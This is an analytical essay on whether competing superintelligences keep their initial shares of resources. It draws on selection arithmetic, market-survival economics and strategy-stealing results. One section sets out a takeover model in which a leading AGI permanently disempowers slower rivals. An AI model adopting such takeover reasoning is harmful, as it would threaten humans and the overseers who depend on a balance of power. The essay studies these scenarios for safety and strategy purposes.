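# Whether initial preferences fix long-run outcomes when many superintelligences compete

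## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one such agent ends up in charge of everything, as many discussions assume, the future depends on what that agent wants. But many superintelligences might arise, want different things, and compete for the same matter, energy and space. One view is that each agent would keep its preferences and its share of resources, so the initial mix of preferences would determine what eventually happens to the universe. The opposing view is that competition would keep changing the mix until whatever competes best had replaced the rest.

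*Preferences* here means what an agent ultimately steers the world towards, excluding what it wants only as a means. An agent that gathers energy to build telescopes has a preference for telescopes, not energy. An agent that wants gardens will probably gather energy too, and much of the dispute depends on that overlap. The *initial distribution* is the share of resources that agents with each kind of preferences hold at the start of the period considered. *Selection* is change in the mix of preferences that happens because agents with some preferences gain resources or successors faster than agents with others. It can occur even if no agent dies, for example when telescope-builders acquire land slightly faster than gardeners.

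A *multipolar world* has many powerful agents, none able to control the rest. Its opposite is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory. A singleton could be a machine, a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic.

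The claim is that in a multipolar world of superintelligences, the initial distribution of preferences determines how far the long-run future satisfies each of them. If telescope-builders start with 30% of the resources and gardeners with 70%, then about 30% of all reachable resources eventually go to telescopes.

The claim depends on what "at the start" means. It could mean when the first superintelligences appear, or much later, once their preferences have stopped changing. A later starting point makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for judging the effect of present choices.

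The question has been discussed since at least 1998 and remains unsettled. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) modelled interstellar colonisation and argued that a selection effect may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) described evolutionary paths that end badly and how a singleton might prevent them. Hanson (2008) argued that the "personality mix" of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Carl Shulman took the other side in a blog post that the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists under 17 September 2012, arguing that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than just spreading. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) argued that selection would stop favouring some values over others among agents that plan far ahead, except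 that it would favour patience. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he named the idea that humans could match any strategy an equally large AI rival uses to gain influence. Joe Carlsmith called the question a classic one in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. In his December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge traced human values back to Malthusian competition, the struggle among populations that have grown to the limit of their resources.

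### Three ways it could go

Suppose AI systems reach human ability and start to improve themselves. At least three futures are plausible from there.

In one scenario, a single system improves far more than the others. It works out how to redesign itself without changing its preferences, then arranges everything it can reach to suit them. Once it has won, competition no longer affects the outcome.

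The improvement could instead spread through a whole economy. Many systems design better successors, which design better ones still, and every designer achieves perfect delegation, meaning that its successors want exactly what it wants. In this case no single system wins outright, and the initial mix of preferences becomes permanent.

In the remaining possibility, the economy is just as crowded, but copying is imperfect and preferences keep changing from one generation to the next. The starting mix has some influence on how they change, as do chance and competitive success.

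Competition continues to shape what the dominant agents want only in the third future. In the first two, there may be a great deal of competition beforehand, but it no longer affects their preferences. The claim describes the second future, perfect delegation, and is hard to assess as a whole because it contains several assumptions that could fail separately.

Perfect copying doesn't by itself keep the mix of preferences steady. If telescope-builders multiply faster than gardeners, the gardeners dwindle to a tiny minority, even if every copy is exact and the gardeners love gardens as much as ever. Exact copying makes selection on preferences more effective, because selection can only build on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next. Christiano made this point about machine intelligence, arguing that if agents could directly control what their successors value, evolution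 could act directly on those values. So exact copying supports the claim only if something else keeps growth rates equal across groups.

### Five conditions

It's more useful to break the claim into parts and ask about each one.

1. **No agent takes everything.** If one agent conquers the rest, the shares the losers once held count for nothing, except where they affected who won.
2. **Preferences pass on intact.** An agent's copies, its successors and its own later self all have to want what the original wanted. Otherwise the resources stay in the family while their purpose changes.
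3. **Growth does not depend on preferences.** Agents that want gardens must gain resources as fast, on average, as agents that want telescopes, or as agents that want nothing except more resources.
4. **Holdings become secure.** At some point it must stop being worthwhile for anyone to take what others have. Until then a loss can always undo an earlier gain, and small advantages go on accumulating.
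5. **Shares determine outcomes.** Controlling 30% of the resources has to translate into getting about 30% of what one wants. It might not, if agents threaten each other, or strike bargains, or care about what happens on each other's territory.

If all five conditions hold, the claim follows, apart from the effects of chance. If some fail, the claim could still be true by coincidence, for example if two kinds of agent lose equal amounts to each other, but that isn't a safe assumption.

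The conditions also depend on one another. The standard defence of the third is that a far-sighted agent can behave like the most competitive agent around and use the resources it gains to pursue its real preferences later. This works only if the second condition holds, since the agent that uses the resources has to want what the agent that gathered them wanted. Making sure of this may take time and effort. An agent that is happy for any successor to prosper, whatever it wants, can skip the checking and grow a little faster. Imperfect copying then causes a difference in growth, so the failure of the second condition makes the third fail too. Such differences matter less if the fourth condition is met, because when holdings become secure early, moderate differences in growth have little time to change the outcome.

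### When one agent takes everything

The first condition is partly a matter of timing. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call it the polarity problem and offer a simple model of it. There are two artificial general intelligences, a leader and a follower. The leader attacks as soon as it can, the follower puts up a defence as soon as it can, and an attack permanently disempowers any rival whose defence isn't finished. Let A be the time needed to plan and carry out an attack, D the time needed for a defence, and L the follower's lag. Both systems also need some time to get going, but the model gives them the same amount, so it cancels. The leader takes everything exactly when

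A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. A lag of more than 10 days is then fatal to the follower. To survive, the follower has to defend faster than the leader attacks, by at least the length of its lag.

Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The leader is bound to win if either the defence or the lag takes longer than the attack. The probability that at least one of these holds is a lower bound on the chance of a takeover. In their worked example, someone expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. For that person, the chance that one system takes everything is at least 92%.

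That figure is an illustration, not a forecast, and nearly all of it comes from the assumed lag of months. The simple model also favours takeover by including only two agents, ruling out bargaining, and assuming that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds. As Millidge mentions, many agents of similar strength would have a further defence, because they could band together to beat any one of them that tried to take over. Still, the inequality shows that the first condition requires either a close race or defences that are much quicker than attacks.

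Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. The first condition could still hold if it did. That condition rules out one agent taking everything, because this would threaten the claim, but it allows a common authority. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing separate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide what it does. If many superintelligences agreed to set up an authority of that kind and wrote their existing shares into its founding rules, there would be a singleton, and the initial distribution would still decide the outcome.

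### The arithmetic of selection

If no agent takes everything, the question becomes how fast the shares move. Let group i be all the agents with one kind of preferences, and suppose its resources grow at a constant rate gᵢ. Starting from Rᵢ(0), after t years it has

Rᵢ(t) = Rᵢ(0) × e^(gᵢt).

Write the same thing for another group j and divide. The total drops out, and what remains is the ratio of the two groups' shares:

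sᵢ(t) / sⱼ(t) = [sᵢ(0) / sⱼ(0)] × e^((gᵢ − gⱼ)t).

So the ratio changes by the factor e^((gᵢ − gⱼ)t), and only the difference between the growth rates matters. This is true whether everyone is getting richer or the total is fixed and one group's gain is another's loss.

A group that starts with 1% of all resources and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everybody else would eventually hold most of them. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the group would have half of all resources when e^(0.001t) = 99, which gives t = ln(99) / 0.001, or about 4,600 years. After another 4,600 years, it would have 99%.

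The time to parity responds very differently to the two inputs:

| Starting share | Advantage of 1 point a year | Advantage of 0.1 points | Advantage of 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 years | 2,200 years | 22,000 years |
| 1% | 460 years | 4,600 years | 46,000 years |
| One in a million | 1,380 years | 13,800 years | 138,000 years |

Cutting the advantage to a tenth makes the wait ten times as long, but cutting the starting share from 1% to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold reduction, only triples it. A large initial majority is therefore weak protection against a small group that reliably grows faster. Even the longest wait in the table is short compared with the timescales people have in mind when they talk about settling galaxies.

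If the growth rates are equal, the exponent is zero, the factor is 1, and the shares stay constant. This is the third condition in mathematical form. The growth rates have to be almost exactly equal if the process runs for a very long time, because even a tiny constant difference eventually outweighs any starting ratio.

But real differences in growth can vary or disappear over time. The exponent is then the sum of the yearly differences over the whole period. Suppose the 0.1-point advantage lasts 500 years and then vanishes because holdings have become secure. The ratio grows by a factor of about 1.65, and the group goes from 1% to roughly 1.6%. If the same advantage lasts 10,000 years, the group finishes with more than 99%. The outcome therefore depends on how strong selection is and when it stops, as well as on whether it exists. The figures here are only examples, since nobody has measured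 the growth advantage of one superintelligence over another. Agents that think and copy themselves quickly could accumulate a large difference in a few calendar years.

### What "fix" could mean

The long-run outcome could depend on initial preferences, on selection, or on both. Initial preferences determine it if the accumulated difference in growth is close to zero and the other conditions hold. Selection determines it if the difference keeps accumulating without limit and the same preferences keep the advantage throughout. In all other cases, both matter. The simplest such case is a finite advantage, where the final shares depend on the starting ratio and the factor that multiplied it. Competition might also have several stable end points, with early events determining which one a world reaches.

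Even where selection decides the outcome, the starting mix limits which preferences can win. The formula multiplies each preference's initial share by some factor, so a share that starts at zero stays at zero. If no agent like the best possible competitor exists at the start, that competitor can take over only if something, such as imperfect copying, introduces its preferences later.

The word "fix" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the initial distribution settles what each kind of preferences gets *in expectation*, averaged over the ways things might turn out, or that it settles the *realised outcome*, what each one actually gets. In a thought experiment from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, each new artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If a single one defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large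 population survives, about 10% of it is aligned. The expected share of aligned systems is 10% in both cases, but with a single winner the realised share is either 0% or 100%.

A takeover breaks the claim about realised outcomes, but the claim about expectations can still hold, provided each side's chance of winning matches its initial share. There is no reason to presume that it does. In the timing model, the leader wins because it is early, and a system can be early without holding much. Luck has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The third condition rules out a systematic link between preferences and growth, but gardeners can still lose resources by chance in a given century, and if they never recover those losses, a run of such centuries can eliminate them without any selection.

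Which sense matters depends on what an agent wants. An agent that values each extra telescope as much as the last should be indifferent between a certain tenth of the universe and a one-in-ten chance of all of it. An agent that mainly wants some telescopes to exist should much prefer the certain tenth, and might accept a considerably smaller share to avoid the gamble. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively take the second attitude on humanity's behalf. They argue that a friendly tenth of a large population could speak up for humans, although humans could still be casualties of persistent conflict among the machines.

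## Do patience, beliefs and risk-taking change who holds the resources?

Even if gardeners and telescope-builders are equally able and have the same opportunities, one group can outgrow the other by using up less of what it has. Economists have studied this since the 1920s. Their models are about households and investors, but most of the mathematics applies to any agents that own things, trade and plan ahead.

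In "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928), Frank Ramsey imagined a society in which some people care less about the future than others. He conjectured that it would settle into two classes, with the thrifty having everything they could want and everyone else living at subsistence level.

In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved that, in the steady state of a model economy, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Households in the model live forever, foresee all prices correctly, and earn both wages and interest. Each has a constant *discount factor* β, the weight it puts on the next period's welfare relative to this period's, so a patient household has a β close to 1. No household can borrow against future wages, and nobody taxes savers or steals from them.

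A household that consumes the same amount every period will keep its capital only if the interest rate r makes up for the waiting, which means β(1 + r) = 1, where β is the household's discount factor. If the most patient household has a β of 0.999, the interest rate settles at about 0.1% a period. A household with a β of 0.99 would need about 1% to keep its capital, so at 0.1% it spends its capital until none is left.

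The impatient households still have their wages only because they are not allowed to borrow against them. A superintelligence might not have that protection, because its labour is computation and it could sell the hardware that the computation runs on.

Becker's result is about where things end up. To see how fast they get there, take agents with logarithmic utility, for whom doubling their consumption is worth the same however much they already have. Such an agent divides its wealth among the periods in proportion to the weights it gives them. The weights are 1, β, β² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − β). So it consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth now and saves a fraction β. If everyone earns the same return R on savings, an agent's wealth w follows

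w(t+1) = βR × w(t).

Divide one agent's wealth by another's and R cancels, which leaves

w₁(t) / w₂(t) = [w₁(0) / w₂(0)] × (β₁/β₂)^t.

If a patient agent has a discount factor of β₁ = 0.999 and a less patient one has β₂ = 0.99, the ratio of the patient agent's wealth to the other's grows by about 0.9% a period. A patient agent that starts with 1% of the total wealth would hold half of it after about 510 periods.

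The gap in growth that makes an agent lose ground this way can't exceed the agent's own discount rate, even if its rival is almost perfectly patient. An agent with a β of 0.999999 that starts with 99% of the wealth will still have half of it after about 4.6 million periods. Differences in patience therefore matter a great deal when one agent discounts by 1% a period and the other hardly discounts at all, but much less when neither discounts much.

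### Patience and altruism

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano extended this reasoning beyond finance. People who care more about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, and give up some victories today. If selection is efficient, he argued, the most influential people in a thousand years will be the ones who cared today about what happens then.

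An agent can care about the future without being altruistic. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making happy people at once, the second can expand unchecked. The first does better to gather and defend resources, as its rival does, or to join with others to stop the rival, and to make happy people later. Selection for patience therefore favors neither agent over the other, because the preferences it removes are about one's own near future. This assumes the altruist can keep up with its rival, which is a separate question.

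History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offered two reasons. First, animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them drives that lead directly to reproduction. Organisations that value growth for its own sake have also expanded more easily than those that have to keep justifying growth as a means. Second, children are very imperfect copies of their parents, so a person's long-term aims seldom survive in their descendants. He expected both obstacles to weaken once agents can plan properly and control what their successors want.

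If he is right, the mix of preferences among patient agents stays the same, but the overall mix can still change a lot. Say gardeners start with 70% of the resources and telescope-builders with 30%. Most gardeners want to sit in a garden soon, so suppose patient agents hold only a tenth of the gardeners' resources but half of the telescope-builders'. The patient holdings are then 7% and 15% of the total. Once the impatient agents have spent almost everything, gardens get about 32% of the universe and telescopes 68%. The outcome still depends on initial preferences, but the initial shares of gardeners and telescope-builders would have predicted the wrong majority. Patience leaves the overall mix unchanged only if patient agents hold the same fraction of each group's resources.

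Christiano thought the sample would be good. He expected people's preferences to resemble their stated moral views once near-term interests were set aside. He guessed that a successful bargain among them would produce an outcome perhaps ten times worse than his own values would, but probably not a thousand times worse. In reply to a reader, he granted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, a possibility his argument didn't address.

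Neil Crawford disputed Christiano's hope for a good future in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Crawford pointed out that religious and political fanatics and ethnic supremacists also care strongly about the long run. If they are as patient as everyone else, selection for patience preserves their share of resources too. That counts against Christiano's hope, but not against the idea that initial long-term preferences persist.

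A more damaging possibility is that fanatics spread faster. Crawford modelled this with the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to track competing types in a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is a group's share, fᵢ is its rate of spread and f̄ is the population's average rate. In one run, people with roughly Christiano's values start at 1% with a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and short-sighted people make up the rest with a rate of 1. Fanatics overtake the first group after a little over five steps. The first group's share keeps growing at the expense of the short-sighted majority, peaks at just over 20%, and then declines as fanatics take over.

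The rates are invented, and Crawford called it rather implausible that any fanatical group would keep such a lead permanently. He thought it equally implausible that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. In another of his examples, several fanatical groups take turns growing fastest, and each shrinks between turns. The altruists are steadier and end up outnumbering them, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are.

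He expects fanatics to do well mostly because they can convert humans, especially frightened or lonely ones. It isn't clear that superintelligences would convert one another that way. His point that ruthless fanatics may seize power where others hesitate carries over better. He added that people who think hard about the long run have good reasons to hesitate, because so much is at stake, they know they can't foresee the consequences, and they aren't sure they would endorse their own values on reflection. A short-sighted agent may take drastic action for some immediate benefit and reshape the future by accident.

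Christiano had conceded part of this in the comments on his essay. He wrote that a competitor that can't reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only through some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. So patient competitors win long contests unless someone ends the contest early with such a victory.

### What mistaken beliefs cost

Two equally patient agents can save the same fraction of their wealth and still end up with very different amounts, because they invest their savings differently. The classic example is a gambler who can repeatedly bet at even money on a coin flip that it wins 60% of the time. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but the first loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Staking 20% of its wealth each time makes that wealth grow by about 2% a round in the long run. Staking 40% makes it shrink slightly, even though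 every bet is favourable.

The engineer John Kelly worked out the best fraction in 1956. The *Kelly rule* maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, or equivalently the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet. The coin game has fixed odds, whereas prices in a market depend on how much money stands behind each opinion. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that something like Kelly's rule still wins in a market, as they recount in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). If a single trader's way of saving and investing gives its wealth share the highest expected growth rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and a savings rate as high as anyone's meets this condition. Some perfectly rational traders don't, and they can lose out to traders whose rules wouldn't be the best plan for anyone.

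The 1992 result is about rules of behaviour. To isolate the effect of beliefs, suppose markets are *complete*, meaning that every possible event has a contract that pays out only if that event happens. Each period either event A or event B occurs, each with probability 0.5. A sober agent believes A has a probability of 0.5, and an overconfident one believes it is 0.6. Both have logarithmic utility and the same patience, so each divides its savings between the A and B contracts in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the two events.

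The overconfident agent's wealth relative to the sober agent's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when A happens and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when B happens. After one A and one B, it has been multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the overconfident agent loses 4% of its relative wealth every two periods on average. A sober agent that started with 1% of the wealth would catch up after about 225 periods. Wealth shares in this market follow Bayes' rule, the same formula a statistician uses to update the probabilities of rival theories.

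Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*:

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − Σ p(s) ln[p(s) / pᵢ(s)].

The sum runs over the possible events s, where p(s) is the true probability of each and pᵢ(s) is the probability that agent i gives it. This sum is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the agent's beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any agent whose index is below the highest in the population vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls towards zero.

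For the overconfident agent the sum is about 0.0204. That is large compared with a typical difference in patience, but enough extra patience can make up for it. With a β of 0.999, the overconfident agent would still drive out an agent with accurate beliefs and a β of 0.97. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the error, so it is much smaller for small errors. For an agent that believed 0.51 instead of 0.5, it would be only about 0.0002 a period, and a rival with accurate beliefs that started with 1% of the resources would need about 23,000 periods to catch up.

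Learning doesn't completely remove the penalty for wrong beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that, all else equal, markets favour some learners over others, even if all of them eventually reach the truth. An agent that starts with more unknown quantities to estimate makes more mistakes while learning. Under standard conditions, each extra unknown reduces its relative wealth by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of observations. Its share of wealth therefore shrinks towards zero, though much more slowly than that of an agent that never learns.

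### When attitude to risk matters

Nothing in the survival index refers to how much an agent dislikes risk. This is surprising, since cautious and bold investors plainly do choose different portfolios. The explanation lies in what an efficient allocation has to look like. If nobody can gain without someone else losing, any two agents' marginal utilities u′(c), the values they put on a little more consumption, satisfy

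u′ᵢ(cᵢ) / u′ⱼ(cⱼ) = k × (βⱼ/βᵢ)^t × (Pⱼ/Pᵢ),

where k is a constant that depends on what each agent started with, and Pᵢ is the probability that agent i gave beforehand to the history that actually occurred. Suppose agent i is less patient or less accurate, so that the right-hand side grows without limit. Agent j can't consume more than there is, so its marginal utility can't fall towards zero. Agent i's must therefore rise towards infinity, and that happens only when its consumption falls towards zero. The shape of its utility function affects how quickly it vanishes, but not whether it does.

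The equation also gives economics' best support for the claim that initial shares persist. If two agents have the same discount factor and the same beliefs, everything on the right except k cancels. The ratio of their marginal utilities then stays constant over time, whatever happens, and the ratio of their consumption stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley proved that discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in any efficient allocation, including one reached by bargaining. Alvaro Sandroni had shown in 2000 that, in an economy whose income comes from a fixed stock of assets, the survivors among equally patient traders all have correct beliefs.

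Equal survival indexes do not keep shares steady. Suppose A and B are again equally likely, and two equally patient agents are equally wrong about them: the first gives A a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4. Every A multiplies the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and every B divides it by 1.5, so the ratio wanders at random. After 10,000 periods, it is quite ordinary for one event to have happened 100 more times than the other, which leaves one agent with practically everything. Later the luck can reverse. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that the agents with the most extreme beliefs in such a tie each hold nearly all the wealth again and again. With more than three possible events, an agent whose beliefs lie between the others' vanishes, even though its survival index is as high as theirs. If ties like this are common, the starting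 shares are a poor guide to who holds what at any particular later time.

Attitude to risk has no effect on who holds the resources in the long run only under certain conditions. Total resources must stay within fixed limits, markets must be complete, there must be a finite number of agents, none of them negligibly small, and the value each agent places on extra consumption must rise without limit as its own consumption approaches zero. If any of these conditions fails, attitude to risk can matter.

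Growth is the most important exception. Let γ be an agent's *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as the agent gets richer. It is 0 for an agent that values each extra unit as much as the last, and 1 for logarithmic utility. If the total grows at a steady rate g, Blume and Easley's formula for two such agents adds (1 − γ)g to the survival index, so agents with a lower γ gain. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise found that survival depends on accuracy, patience and relative risk aversion together. (His index has the opposite sign, so there the lowest one survives.)

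Blume and Easley observe that the same thing happens in a growing economy with no uncertainty, so risk itself has little to do with it. An agent with a high γ consumes more now because it expects to be richer later, when a little more consumption will be worth less to it. If the economy is shrinking, agents with a high γ have the advantage instead.

The effect can be very large. If two equally patient agents have correct beliefs, but one has γ = 1 and the other has γ = 2, the equation for marginal utilities makes the first agent's consumption proportional to the square of the second's. When the first agent's consumption grows a million-fold, the second's grows only a thousand-fold. The difference would be far greater for a civilisation that spreads from one planet to many galaxies. But it depends on total growth and stops accumulating when growth stops. Reachable matter and energy are finite,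 so this kind of selection must eventually end.

A very large population can have a similar effect. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) points out that when each trader is a negligible part of the economy, one trader can grow without limit even while the total stays bounded, so the curvature of its preferences matters as it does in a growing economy. A world with billions of small superintelligences may be closer to this case than to a market with a few large traders.

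When markets are incomplete, an agent can gain wealth relative to others because its beliefs are wrong. In Blume and Easley's example, two equally patient agents save through a single asset. One knows that the asset doubles in value each period, and the other wrongly believes that it triples. Both have γ = ½, which makes them save more when they expect higher returns. The informed agent saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths, so the informed agent's wealth falls by a third relative to the optimist's every period. If they start with equal wealth, the informed agent's share of the total drops below 2% after ten periods.

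The informed agent would bet that the asset won't triple, but no contract allows that bet. In a somewhat more complicated version of the example with a complete market, the optimist vanishes instead. Blume and Easley also mention a case by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses out in a market with only money and one risky asset. Logarithmic utility protects an agent from losing to the optimist as the informed agent does, because an agent with that utility saves the same fraction β whatever return it expects. This fits Sandroni's remark, reported by Blume and Easley, that incomplete markets still favour traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs.

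Superintelligences might write better contracts than people do, but complete markets require a contract for everything that could affect anyone's wealth, including events that only one side can observe. They also require someone to make the loser pay. Agents that can't verify each other's claims about a distant star system can't easily bet on what is happening there.

### The agent that stakes everything

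An agent that values the billionth telescope as much as the first has utility that is linear in resources. It violates the last of the conditions for ignoring risk, because extra consumption is worth no more to it when it has almost nothing than when it has plenty. If it is offered a bet that is equally likely to lose the stake or return 2.1 times the stake, it stakes everything, because each unit staked returns 1.05 on average. It does the same if the offer is repeated.

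Suppose an agent starts with a millionth of all resources and each round stakes everything it has on a bet with an even chance of paying back 2.1 times the stake or nothing. If everyone else's holdings stay the same, its expected share after ten rounds is about 1.6 millionths. But it loses everything unless it wins all ten bets, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and would leave it with nearly 1,700 times what it began with. So although its expected share grows, the initial distribution almost certainly fails to describe the actual outcome. Under the Kelly rule, the agent would have staked less than 5% of its wealth each round, for growth of about 0.1% a round.

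The agent wants the highest expected number of telescopes, and this is how to get it, so it isn't making a mistake. Even so, agents with preferences like this tend to disappear in the long run.

A bigger group of linear agents lasts longer, because some members are likely to be lucky, but any finite group eventually goes broke if it keeps playing. Suppose 1,024 linear agents each bet on their own coin. After ten rounds, on average one of them is left, and it is very rich. After thirty rounds, the chance that even one has anything left is about one in a million. In 1991 the economists DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that luck could help overconfident investors as a group, since most of them fail but a lucky few grow fast enough to raise the group's share. Blume and Easley replied that this works only if the group is infinite.

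The outcome depends heavily on whom the agents bet against. If the 1,024 agents bet only with each other, at fair odds, the group loses nothing. They pair off and stake everything on a coin toss, the winners pair off again, and after ten rounds one agent has everything. If they all want telescopes, the share of resources going to telescopes doesn't change. But if each wants something different, luck decides which of the 1,024 preferences gets the whole pool.

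A linear agent could also divide its wealth among thousands of independent bets. Its average return would then be close to a sure 5% a round, and ruin would be very unlikely. It has no reason to prefer this, since the expected total is the same, but even the slightest dislike of risk would lead it to divide its wealth this way. The main danger comes from gambles that nobody can divide, such as a war or an attempt to seize a unique resource.

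An agent that never stakes everything can still go broke while following a sensible-looking plan. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 paper by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay out. The best policy for such a firm caps the earnings it keeps in reserve. A run of losses eventually exceeds the cap, so these firms almost surely fail, while firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting forever. An agent that spends everything above a fixed reserve on gardens is in the same position.

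### Differences that superintelligences would keep

Mistaken beliefs seem the most likely of these differences to fade. Accurate beliefs usually help an agent get more of what it wants, whatever that is, so it has reason to correct its mistakes, and a superintelligence would be good at that. It could also learn from others. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the standard selection models to agents whose beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. It gives conditions under which these agents' opposite biases balance out, whereas ordinary selection would keep only the most accurate agent and lose what the others knew.

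I expect beliefs to converge fastest about things that happen often. A superintelligence can measure the failure rate of its solar panels very precisely. But agents may get decisive evidence only once about whether another civilisation lies ahead or a new weapon will work, and those with different starting assumptions could stake a great deal on the answer before then.

Agents could also differ in how they decide when they don't know the odds. Some people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, and economists model this with an agent that judges each option by the worst of several probability estimates. Blume and Easley report Condie's 2008 finding that such agents can survive alongside ordinary ones with correct beliefs as long as the total to be shared is certain. If the total is at risk, they either earn less by avoiding the risk or act as if their worst-case estimate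 were true, and in both cases they vanish. A superintelligence might see this habit as an error and drop it, or see it as part of what it wants.

Impatience is harder to dismiss as an error. An agent that wants gardens this century more than gardens in a million years has made no mistake that better evidence would correct. It also doesn't lose by its own standards when its share of resources shrinks, because it has traded later gardens for earlier ones that it values more. The starting mix of preferences still shapes the outcome in this case, but those preferences cover when each agent wants things as well as what it wants, so the final shares needn't resemble the initial ones.

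How much this matters depends on how impatient superintelligences are. An agent that cares about the total number of telescopes over all time hardly discounts the future, and two such agents could keep their relative shares for a very long time. An agent built to finish tasks by the end of the week may save nothing for the next century. In a world with both kinds, the impatient agents would soon hold very little of the resources.

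What an agent wants often shapes its attitude to risk too. An agent that wants as many telescopes as possible values each extra one about as much as the last, so it is close to risk-neutral. An agent that wants every species of orchid to survive somewhere is cautious, because the first few gardens achieve most of what it wants. During a long period of growth, the telescope-builder has the advantage because it is more willing to wait. But if the same period offers large, indivisible gambles, the telescope-builder is also more likely to take them and lose everything.

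## Can an agent with any preferences copy the most competitive strategy?

An agent that wants to plant gardens, and is losing ground to agents that want to build telescopes, can gather energy, land and allies exactly as they do, then plant gardens at the end instead of building telescopes. If every agent can always do this, what an agent wants has no effect on how fast it grows. This idea is called *strategy-stealing*, a term from the mathematics of board games.

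### Hex and Chomp

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1952 that whoever moves first can always win. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out his argument. Hex can't end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, pretend it isn't there, and follow that strategy. (If the strategy calls for the cell that already holds the stone, the first player puts a new stone anywhere else.) An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

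A similar argument applies to Chomp, in which two players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a chosen square along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever has to eat the poisoned bottom-left square loses. Suppose the first player takes only the top-right square. If the second player has a winning reply, the first player could have made that same bite at the start, leaving the same squares. So the first player can win on any bar larger than one square.

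The copied strategy in these proofs is hypothetical, so no player watches an opponent and imitates it. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) points out that the proofs don't supply an actual winning first move. The Hex argument also requires that each player can make moves equivalent to the other's and that having more stones is never a disadvantage.

### Taylor's theorem

Hex has a single winner, but competing superintelligences might each end up with a share. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proved a result about shares in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Her model has n players, who each choose an action. Player i then receives a share

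sᵢ(X, A₁, ..., Aₙ),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the actions and X is some fact about the world that the players may not know. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, which makes the game *unit-sum*. The game is also *symmetric*: if players swap actions, they swap shares. A *coalition* is a set of players who plan together, and its *policy* is a probability distribution over what its members do.

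Taylor's theorem covers a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that gets it at least (k − 1)/k of the resources in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

The proof is short. Take 100 equally powerful players, of whom 80 are gardeners and 20 are telescope-builders, so that k = 5.

1. Divide the gardeners into four teams of 20.
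2. Have each team choose its actions at random from the same distribution that the telescope-builders use, independently of the other teams.
3. There are now five teams of 20 acting in the same way. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each team expects one fifth. The telescope-builders get a fifth and the gardeners get four fifths.

If the numbers don't divide evenly, the leftover gardeners can do anything. There are still k teams with equal expected shares, so the telescope-builders' expected share is at most 1/k.

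The gardeners don't need to know X. If the telescope-builders head for a particular star cluster because they know it's rich, the gardeners can do well by sending ships there in the same proportions without knowing why. The gardeners also don't need to be especially well organised. Each team only has to keep its plans secret among 20 members, just as the telescope-builders do, so being part of a larger group doesn't make its moves easier to spy on and anticipate.

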